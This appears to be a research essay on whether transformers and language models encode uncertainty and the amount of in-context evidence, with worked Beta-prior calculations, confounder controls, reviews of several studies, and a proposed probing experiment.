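The counts in the table match only under a uniform prior, and a network may have a different one. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that several open language models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word, before the models were shown any flips. The prompts were 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads.

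If a model's prior is Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7, the four sets of counts in the table give predictions of 0.69, 0.67, 0.64 and 0.61. A unit that encodes only the prediction would then appear to encode uncertainty.

Describing the coin in the prompt may not replace the model's prior. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 whatever bias the prompt stated. People can also neglect a stated prior. In another experiment in Tversky's report, students learned that a coin had a 90 percent chance of favouring heads, then saw five heads in ten spins. An even split is no evidence either way, so their answer should have stayed at 90 percent, but the median judgement was 60 percent.

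Without examples, the prediction depends only on the prior's mean. Beta(0.7, 0.3) and Beta(7, 3) have the same mean, but the prediction changes much faster with evidence under the first. Adding a single head distinguishes them, because it raises the prediction from 0.70 to 0.85 under Beta(0.7, 0.3) and to 0.73 under Beta(7, 3). With Beta(7, 3), the prediction is 0.60 after 2 heads in 5 flips, 5 in 10, 23 in 40 or 53 in 90.

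A real network may not follow the Beta formulas exactly, so these counts are only a starting point for matching its measured predictions. Short prompts allow few adjustments. With three examples and a uniform prior, the only possible predictions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It is therefore easier to take the target from the shortest prompt and adjust the longer ones to match.

The easiest way to keep the prediction fixed as the number of examples changes is to split the examples evenly between the two answers. If the prior is symmetric between the answers, 2 of 4 and 20 of 40 both give a prediction of exactly 0.5, however strong the prior is. The share is also 0.5 in both cases, so a probe can't use a difference between the share and the prediction. The predictions no longer match if the prior favours one answer. Under Beta(7, 3), for example, they would be 0.64 and 0.54.

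But an even split is also the weakest test of whether a signal is general, because it covers only a prediction of 0.5. That prediction is unusual because it favors neither outcome and the next outcome is as uncertain as it can be. An even split also makes some different quantities indistinguishable. For instance, the count of negative examples is always half the total, so a unit that tracks it correlates perfectly with a unit that counts all examples. An experimenter could start with even splits to check that the method works, but would then need to repeat the comparison at other predictions, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

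### What else changes with the number of examples

Even with matched predictions, a prompt with 98 examples differs from one with three in several ways that have nothing to do with evidence.

| Confounder | How it could imitate uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length and token position | The question comes much later in the long prompt | Add filler text to the short prompt |
| Order and recency | The latest examples may count for more | Shuffle the examples and average the results |
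| Repetition | The same phrase recurs dozens of times | Vary the wording |
| Runs | Streaks and cycles can suggest a rule | Compare different orders of the same examples |

Filler text makes the prompts equally long, but if it stands between the examples and the question, it moves the examples further away. If it comes first, the network still reads prose in one prompt and a list in the other. A stricter control uses a single list with two coins, for example 3 flips of a red coin, 2 of them heads, mixed with 98 flips of a blue coin, 59 of them heads. The experimenter asks about the red coin in one version and the blue coin in the other. Under a uniform prior for each coin, both predictions are 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.20 for red and 0.05 for blue. The two prompts differ in one word, and swapping the colours in half of the lists removes any effect of that word. However, a network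 might assume that the coins are alike. The blue flips would then also make it more certain about the red coin, and the difference between the versions would shrink.

Shuffling keeps the last few examples from being systematically positive or negative, but it doesn't help if the early ones have little effect on the network's prediction. Gupta and colleagues describe this kind of forgetting with a discount factor γ, which multiplies both parameters of the Beta distribution before each new flip adds 1 to one of them. The sum of the parameters, which measures the amount of evidence, then approaches 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. At that limit, one more negative example lowers a prediction of 0.60 to 0.54, whether the prompt has 100 examples or 1,000. An internal signal that stops changing after a few dozen examples may therefore accurately reflect the evidence that the network still uses. Gupta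 and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models gave less weight to information in the middle of a prompt, which is another reason to vary where each example appears.

A language model can become more certain simply by reading the same text again, as GPT-2 Small did with repeated passages. Varying the wording reduces this effect, provided the short and long prompts draw on the same stock of phrases. The experimenter can also test for the effect by adding repetition without new evidence, a control similar to sham noise in an image. For example, after three coin flips, the prompt could restate the three results many times in different words and make clear that nobody flipped the coin again. If a signal changes as much with the restatements as with new flips, it is responding to the amount of text.

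The order of the labels can create a pattern that the experimenter did not intend. Repeating a block of one negative example followed by three positive ones ten times gives 30 positives out of 40, but anyone who notices the cycle will expect the next example to be negative. Random orders can mislead too. In an essay reprinted in the Tversky collection *Preference, Belief, and Similarity*, Tversky and Gilovich asked 100 basketball fans to classify sequences of 21 hits and misses. 65 percent of the fans saw streak shooting in a sequence in which a hit was as likely to follow a miss as another hit.

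Shuffling alone does not make labels switch equally often in short and long prompts. In a random order, neighbouring labels differ two thirds of the time on average with 2 positives and 1 negative, but slightly less than half the time with 59 positives and 39 negatives. The experimenter can include the switching rate in the regression, and also compare long prompts that have the same counts but different numbers of switches. For an observer who treats the examples as independent, their order affects neither the prediction nor the uncertainty.

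### Varying the proportion instead

The reverse experiment fixes the number of examples and varies the proportion of positives. This keeps the length of the prompt the same, but not the uncertainty about the rate. For a given number of examples, the variance of the rate is proportional to m(1 − m), so it falls as the prediction m moves away from 0.5. To hold it constant, the experimenter has to use fewer examples when the proportion is more extreme. These are the values under a uniform prior:

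| Positive examples | Prediction | Standard deviation of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 22 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 18 of 22 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 11 of 13 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 of 13 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Between the first two rows, a unit that counts examples stays the same, while a signal of uncertainty about the rate should fall slightly. Between the first and third rows, the signal of uncertainty should stay the same, while the count falls from 22 to 13. The experimenter again needs filler text or a second coin for this comparison, because the prompts differ in length.

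The variance of the next outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.16 between those two rows, so a signal that follows uncertainty about the outcome should change even though uncertainty about the rate does not. In the behavioural test, one more negative example lowers the prediction by 0.02 after 11 positives in 22 examples and by 0.05 after 11 in 13, although the variance of the rate is the same. The drops therefore need rescaling before they are compared, and multiplying each by 1 − m gives 0.01 in both cases.

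The last two rows have the same number of examples, the same uncertainty about the rate and the same uncertainty about the next outcome, but opposite predictions. This makes them a variance-matched pair, as long as the network's prior treats the two answers alike. But the pair can't rule out a signal that tracks distance from 0.5, so the experimenter still needs to compare 11 of 22 with 11 of 13.

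## How transformers respond to more examples at the same proportion

Few published experiments match their prompts this closely. Most add examples and let the model's prediction move towards the right answer, so the estimate and the amount of evidence change together. These experiments show fairly clearly that transformers learn from extra examples, but they are much weaker evidence that a transformer tracks how many examples its estimate is based on.

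### Coin flips in language models

Gupta and colleagues gave open language models lists of up to 100 flips of a biased coin and measured how far the predicted probability of heads was from the coin's true bias. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer, but a gap remained even after 100. Larger models did no better, and in one family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was mostly worse than the smaller ones. The researchers concluded that the updates were broadly Bayesian and that most of the error came from the models' initial preference for heads.

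The prediction changed with the sample size in this experiment. Under a Beta(7, 3) prior and a coin that lands on heads 20 percent of the time, the ideal prediction is 0.70 before any flips, 0.45 after 2 heads in 10 and 0.25 after 20 heads in 100. A model that followed this curve exactly would have to use the number of flips in some form. But any unit that encoded the prediction would follow the same curve, so activations recorded during this experiment couldn't reveal a separate signal for the amount of evidence.

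A second experiment suggests that the amount of evidence behind the models' predictions soon stops growing. Gupta and colleagues switched the coin's bias from 75 to 25 percent heads halfway through 100 flips, and fitted the discount factor γ from the previous section to each model's predictions. With this discounting, the evidence can't exceed the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) flips. At that limit, one more tail multiplies the predicted probability of heads by γ.

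| Model | Fitted γ | Limit on the evidence (flips) | Prediction of 0.60 after one more tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.55 |

An ideal observer with a uniform prior and 98 flips of a stable coin would lower the prediction only to 0.594. Taken literally, the fitted values mean that none of these models distinguishes 20 flips from 100. However, the coin's bias changed in this experiment, and an observer who allows for change should also discount old flips. Fitting γ on flips of a coin with a constant bias would show how much of the discounting is forgetting. If Gemma's value stayed at 0.31, its prediction would be at least 0.69 after every head, however long the list.

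### What reasoning changes

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reached a less favourable conclusion about models that answer without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps. One task was to identify a fictional protein. The prompt listed eight possible classes with their prior probabilities, described how each kind of experiment behaves, and gave the results so far. The model then had to state the probability of each class. In the simpler version, a formula gives the exact answer.

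Without reasoning, the stated probabilities were already far from the exact ones after a few experiments. The final probability of the true class was more than 30 percentage points below what an ideal agent would have reached by choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, the error was close to zero however many results the prompt contained, and the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro's reasoning correctly called for a simulation, but the model had no way to run one and made up the output. Giving it a Python tool brought the error close to zero again.

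The prediction moved with the evidence here too, so something else must explain the disagreement with Gupta and colleagues. The protein task is much harder, since the model must combine several probability distributions instead of continuing a list of coin flips. The two studies also scored errors differently. Gupta and colleagues used the total variation distance, which for a coin flip is the difference in the probability of heads. Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for ruling out something that is still possible.

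If the correct probabilities of two classes are 0.9 and 0.1, a model that assigns 0.8 and 0.2 and a model that assigns 1 and 0 are both off by 0.1 in total variation. With the zero replaced by one in a million, as in the protein study, the KL divergence is 0.04 nats for the first model and 1.06 nats for the second. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models without reasoning often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. A score based on the estimate alone would miss this error.

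Reasoning also makes it harder to look for uncertainty inside the model. Once a model has written "the probability is 0.83", the number is part of its input, and a probe could read it from there. An experimenter should record the activations before the model starts to write.

The probabilities a model states are also a poor basis for matching prompts. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in a single conversation, the answers broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini-2.5-Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Matched prompts are separate conversations by design, so the experimenter should match them on the probabilities of the answer tokens instead.

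### Small transformers with known answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown priors by training a small transformer from scratch on data for which they can calculate the ideal predictions. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, did this with networks of under 3 million parameters. In one task, a random code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. The network is given some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new symbol. After j pairs, 20 − j outputs remain equally likely, so the ideal prediction has an entropy of log₂(20 − j) bits. The entropy of the trained network's predictions was within 0.003 bits of this value on average.

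Agarwal and colleagues also found that, late in training, the outputs of the network's attention layers lay along a smooth curve ordered by entropy. For new symbols, the number of pairs determines everything else, including entropy, so this ordering doesn't establish that the outputs encode uncertainty.

| Pairs seen | Outputs left | Entropy (bits) | Error probability of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
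| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also a curve ordered by the number of pairs and by difficulty. The network receives a separate learned code for each position in the sequence, so it could produce such a curve without calculating any uncertainty. A variant of the task could separate these explanations. If some codes paired the 20 symbols with only 12 possible outputs, and the prompt said which, a network that had seen 4 pairs in one code and 12 in another could face 8 remaining outputs in both. (The shorter code would have to leave 8 of its symbols out.)

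The second task separates position in the sequence from uncertainty. A hidden state jumps at random among five values and produces a symbol at each step, and the network has to infer the state from the symbols. The entropy rises and falls depending on which symbols the network sees, and the predictions change along with it. Over 20 steps, the network's average error was only 0.000075 bits. But because the hidden state keeps changing, old symbols become less informative, and an ideal observer is not generally surer after 20 steps than after 10. The task therefore tests how well a network tracks uncertainty, but not whether it accumulates evidence about something fixed.

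The ablations (experiments that remove parts of a network) don't isolate uncertainty either. In the code task, removing any one layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. Damaging the prediction almost always changes its entropy, so this result shows that the network needs all its layers to predict well. In a network for the hidden-state task, switching off attention in the top two layers mainly increased the error on sequences longer than those used in training. The error was 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps, but 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 at 50, compared with 0.013 and 0.029 for the intact network at those two longer lengths. Experiments that vary the number of examples should keep every prompt within the range of lengths used in training, because errors on longer prompts can look like a response to the evidence.

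A comparison with other architectures shows how a linear probe for entropy can mislead. Mamba, a network that reads a sequence step by step into a memory of fixed size, tracked the hidden state well, with an entropy error of 0.024 bits. Yet a linear probe on its last layer explained only 40 percent of the variation in entropy. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, had an error of 0.41 bits, and the probe explained almost none of the variation. Mamba's 40 percent may reflect the limits of linear probes, because entropy is a curved function of the probabilities. With two states, entropy is the same at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and highest at 0.5, so a layer that encoded the probability perfectly could have no linear relation with entropy.

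### Weights on a few possible tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a more detailed code. They trained transformers on sequences of rolls from three biased dice, without telling the network which die produced a sequence. For each die k, they calculated a task vector θₖ, the average activation late in that die's sequences minus the average over all dice. Earlier in a sequence, the activations were approximately

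h = μₜ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν,

where μₜ is the average activation at position t, ν depends on the latest roll, and the weights β are positive and add up to 1. The weights closely followed the ideal observer's probabilities for the three dice.

The network also uses these weights to make its predictions. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the predictions moved towards the mixture of dice that the new weights implied, and the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This is better causal evidence than an ablation, because the experimenters chose a new belief and correctly predicted the resulting output.

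In this geometry, the network is uncertain when the activations are near the centre of a triangle and certain when they are near a corner. No linear probe can measure the distance from the centre, because the three task vectors add up to zero, so a probe whose output rises towards two of the corners must fall towards the third. This code is an example of distributional confidence, and a search for a single direction that represents uncertainty would miss it.

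However, these tests do not clearly separate the weights from the prediction. Unless one die is a mixture of the others, the predicted probabilities of the six faces determine the three weights, so a layer that encoded only the prediction would pass the same tests. Three coins that land heads 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time would separate the two. Before any flips, the weights are equal and the predicted probability of heads is 0.5. After 10 heads and 10 tails, the prediction is still 0.5, but the ideal weight on the 50 percent coin is 0.98. If the activations moved from the centre to that coin's corner, the network would be representing more than its prediction.

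The analysis can't detect a general count of the rolls either, because subtracting the average activation at each position removes any signal that grows with sequence length in the same way for all three dice. An ideal observer doesn't need such a count here, since the probabilities of the dice contain everything relevant to later rolls.

Knowing the number of rolls becomes useful when the die can have any probabilities. Yan and colleagues came closer to this case by adding many rare dice to the training data. Transformers trained on enough of them could also predict rolls of new dice, using a part of the activations almost at right angles to the task vectors. Removing that part erased 96 percent of what the network normally gained from context on new dice, but only 4 percent on the three common ones. The researchers link this part to the frequencies of the faces seen so far. A frequency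 of one half is the same after 4 rolls and after 40, so it remains open whether the network also encodes the number of rolls.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern when prompts listed statements by one of three fictional people. As the number of statements grew from 0 to 128, the weight on the right person rose from one third to 0.95. No exact posterior exists for comparison.

### Probing for the statistics of a sequence

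*What Should Embeddings Embed?*, an earlier study by Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), comes closest to a direct search for the amount of evidence. They started from sufficient statistics, which are summaries that contain everything a sequence reveals about its source. For coin flips, the number of heads and the number of flips are enough. A network that predicts perfectly must keep such a summary in some form. To look for it, they trained three-layer transformers on sequences from several kinds of source and probed the last token.

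The probes recovered the mean and the precision (one divided by the variance) of Gaussian sequences, the share of heads in coin flips, and the mean of exponentially distributed numbers. They also worked on Gaussian sequences centred on 5, although the training sequences were centred on 1. The precision is the most interesting result because these networks' training loss depended only on how well they estimated the next number. This suggests that probes can recover the noise level from a network even when its training task doesn't require it.

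Zhang and colleagues checked whether the network had simply stored the sequence. A probe on the activations at the tenth number could recover that number perfectly but the other nine only roughly. This helps answer the objection that a probe may be reading a copy of the input, at least for linear probes.

But each sequence in a dataset had the same number of observations. In the coin task, the estimate therefore determines the uncertainty. With n flips and a uniform prior, the variance of the coin's rate is m(1 − m)/(n + 3), which depends only on the prediction m when n is fixed. The Gaussian sequences did differ in noise at similar means, so they are evidence that the transformer represents noise, but they can't show whether it represents n.

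### When the measure produces the pattern

Other studies have varied the number of examples and calculated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from the model's outputs. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained transformers on problems of the form z = ax + by, using arithmetic that wraps around at a number p, like the hours on a clock. The models had to infer a and b from examples. As the number of examples increased from 1 to 32, accuracy rose and aleatoric uncertainty fell, but epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell.

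Qchohi and Rossi measured uncertainty about the network's weights. This result would be odd if they had measured uncertainty about a and b, which should shrink on average as examples accumulate. They sampled several sets of weights and calculated epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is high only when the sampled networks confidently disagree. A simplified case with two sampled networks and four possible answers produces the same pattern.

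| Number of examples | First network | Second network | Average entropy, "aleatoric" (bits) | Disagreement, "epistemic" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 25% for each answer | 25% for each answer | 2 | 0 |
| Some | Certain of answer 1 | Certain of answer 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Many | Certain of answer 1 | Certain of answer 1 | 0 | 0 |

With very few examples, both networks give uncertain predictions, and the measure counts this shared uncertainty as aleatoric. But the task contains no noise, so all the uncertainty comes from the lack of examples. If p is prime, one example usually leaves all p answers to a new question equally likely, and a second independent example determines a and b.

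The researchers found the pattern with two methods of sampling weights and took this as a sign that it reflects how the network learns. But both methods use the same formula, so the formula could still be the cause. Plotting the entropy of the average prediction by itself would show whether the network's overall uncertainty ever rose.

In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced some of the answers in the examples with random ones, and both measures rose. The question always had a definite answer, so for an ideal observer the noise only weakens the evidence about a and b, and epistemic uncertainty should rise. Accuracy changed in both experiments, and the researchers didn't test each number of examples at each level of noise.

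In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave larger language models up to several hundred examples of tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They report that epistemic uncertainty fell as the number of examples grew. This may not contradict the rise and fall, because they use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" the other way round and vary the examples in the prompt instead of the weights.

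| Quantity | Name in Qchohi and Rossi | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the individual predictions | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Entropy of the average prediction minus that average | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

With the names aligned, the average entropy fell in both studies. This is unsurprising because both models also became more accurate, and a model that puts more probability on one answer has lower entropy whether or not it is sensitive to the number of examples.

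Wang and colleagues controlled for repetition by giving Llama-3.1-8B prompts that contained either many different examples or the same 4 or 10 examples repeated. Only different examples reduced the average entropy effectively, so prompt length alone can't explain the drop. But the different examples also taught the model more about the task, so its estimates still changed along with the evidence.

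*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* comes closest to holding the prediction fixed. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the expected drop in entropy after one more example. In one experiment, the model classified points on a line, given a growing number of labelled examples. At the boundary between the two classes, the ideal prediction is close to 0.5 however many examples the prompt contains. Estimated epistemic uncertainty there fell as the number of examples grew, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high.

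A network sensitive to the amount of evidence should produce this pattern. With a uniform prior and an even split, one further example lowers the expected entropy by 0.029 bits after 2 examples and by 0.0014 bits after 20, although the prediction is 0.5 in both cases. However, the study did not match the model's actual predictions at the boundary, so small shifts away from 0.5 could have contributed to the fall. It also measured only the model's outputs, and its estimate assumes that the model behaves roughly like a Bayesian observer.

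The same method gave mixed results in a game where the model chose repeatedly between five buttons with different chances of a reward. An external rule added a bonus for uncertain buttons to encourage exploration. When the best button gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the bonus was large, the average loss compared with always choosing that button was 0.158 when the rule used total variance and 0.105 when it used only the epistemic part. When the best button gave a reward 60 percent of the time, the order reversed, with losses of 0.100 for total variance and 0.124 for the epistemic part.

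Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, used function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. As the number of examples grew, vectors calculated from prompts with neighbouring numbers of examples became almost identical in direction. This suggests that the model's representation of the task stabilises. The vectors may still carry information about the number of examples in their length, because the researchers compared them by cosine similarity, which ignores length and would be exactly 1 even if a vector grew with every example while keeping its direction.

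Chung and colleagues also flipped some of the labels in the examples. On one set of questions, their activation-based measure of aleatoric uncertainty in Qwen2.5-7B had a rank correlation of 0.751 with the share of flipped labels, compared with 0.737 for the entropy of the answer. Flipping labels also changes the model's estimate, which may account for most of this correlation.

### The missing experiment

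No published study appears to have held a transformer's prediction fixed while varying the number of examples, then tested whether its activations encode the amount of evidence. A small transformer trained on coin flips would be a good place to start, because the experimenter controls the prior. The experiment could combine five predictions with four list lengths. The table gives the number of heads for each combination under a uniform prior.

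| Flips | Prediction 0.2 | Prediction 0.4 | Prediction 0.5 | Prediction 0.6 | Prediction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 18 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 38 | 7 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 31 |
| 98 | 19 | 39 | 49 | 59 | 79 |

Within each column, the ideal prediction is constant, while the uncertainty about the coin's rate falls by about two thirds from top to bottom. The experimenter would check that the network's predictions match the ideal one, and that one more tail changes them less after 98 flips than after 8. The experimenter would then train a linear probe on four of the columns to predict the standard deviation of the rate, and test it on the fifth.

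A probe could pass this test by counting flips. To rule that out, the network should also train on a second kind of coin, marked by a symbol at the start of the list. This coin's rates follow a Beta(11, 11) prior, which clusters them around one half and has the same effect as 20 additional flips.

| Kind of coin | Heads | Ideal belief | Standard deviation of the rate | Answer from a probe that counts flips |
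|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 23 of 38 | Beta(24, 16) | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Clustered prior | 13 of 18 | Beta(24, 16) | 0.077 | 0.107 |
| Clustered prior | 25 of 38 | Beta(36, 24) | 0.063 | 0.077 |

The prediction is 0.60 in every row. Compared with the first row, the second has a different number of flips but the same uncertainty, and the third has a different uncertainty but the same number of flips. Training the probe on two or three kinds of coin and testing it on another would be best, because a probe trained on only one kind could learn the count instead of the uncertainty. The earlier sections' controls for order, repetition and copying also apply here.

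A regression task can show whether the probe works. Once the mean is fixed, the width of the belief doesn't affect the next prediction for yes-or-no outcomes, but it does for numerical ones. Suppose a network estimates a quantity with a prior variance of 1 from readings with a noise variance of 0.25. One reading of 1 and six readings that average 0.83 both give an estimate of 0.8. The variance for the next reading is 0.45 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, so training rewards the network for distinguishing the two cases. If the probe fails even on this task, its failure on coins would be weak evidence about the network.

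Intervening is harder in a transformer than in a recurrent network. When a new flip arrives, a transformer can still access all the earlier flips, so changing the activations only at the latest token may have no effect. The experimenter would need to change the proposed signal at the earlier positions too. A recurrent network is a useful comparison because its current state holds all the information it has about earlier flips. In either network, replacing the 98-flip list's signal with the 8-flip list's should make the next tail lower the prediction from 0.60 to about 0.55, rather than to 0.594.

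In an ordinary language model, the experimenter has to match measured predictions. The fitted discount factors suggest starting with lists of 2 to 20 examples in such a model, because longer lists may add nothing the model uses.

Several results would count against the idea that the signal found by the probe encodes uncertainty. The probe's output might track the number of flips even when the two kinds of coin call for equal uncertainty, or the probe might fail on predictions left out of its training. The signal might change as much when the prompt repeats old flips as when it adds new ones. Finally, changing the signal might not affect the network's updates, even though the network correctly updates less after long lists. The network would then be sensitive to the amount of evidence, but not because of that signal.
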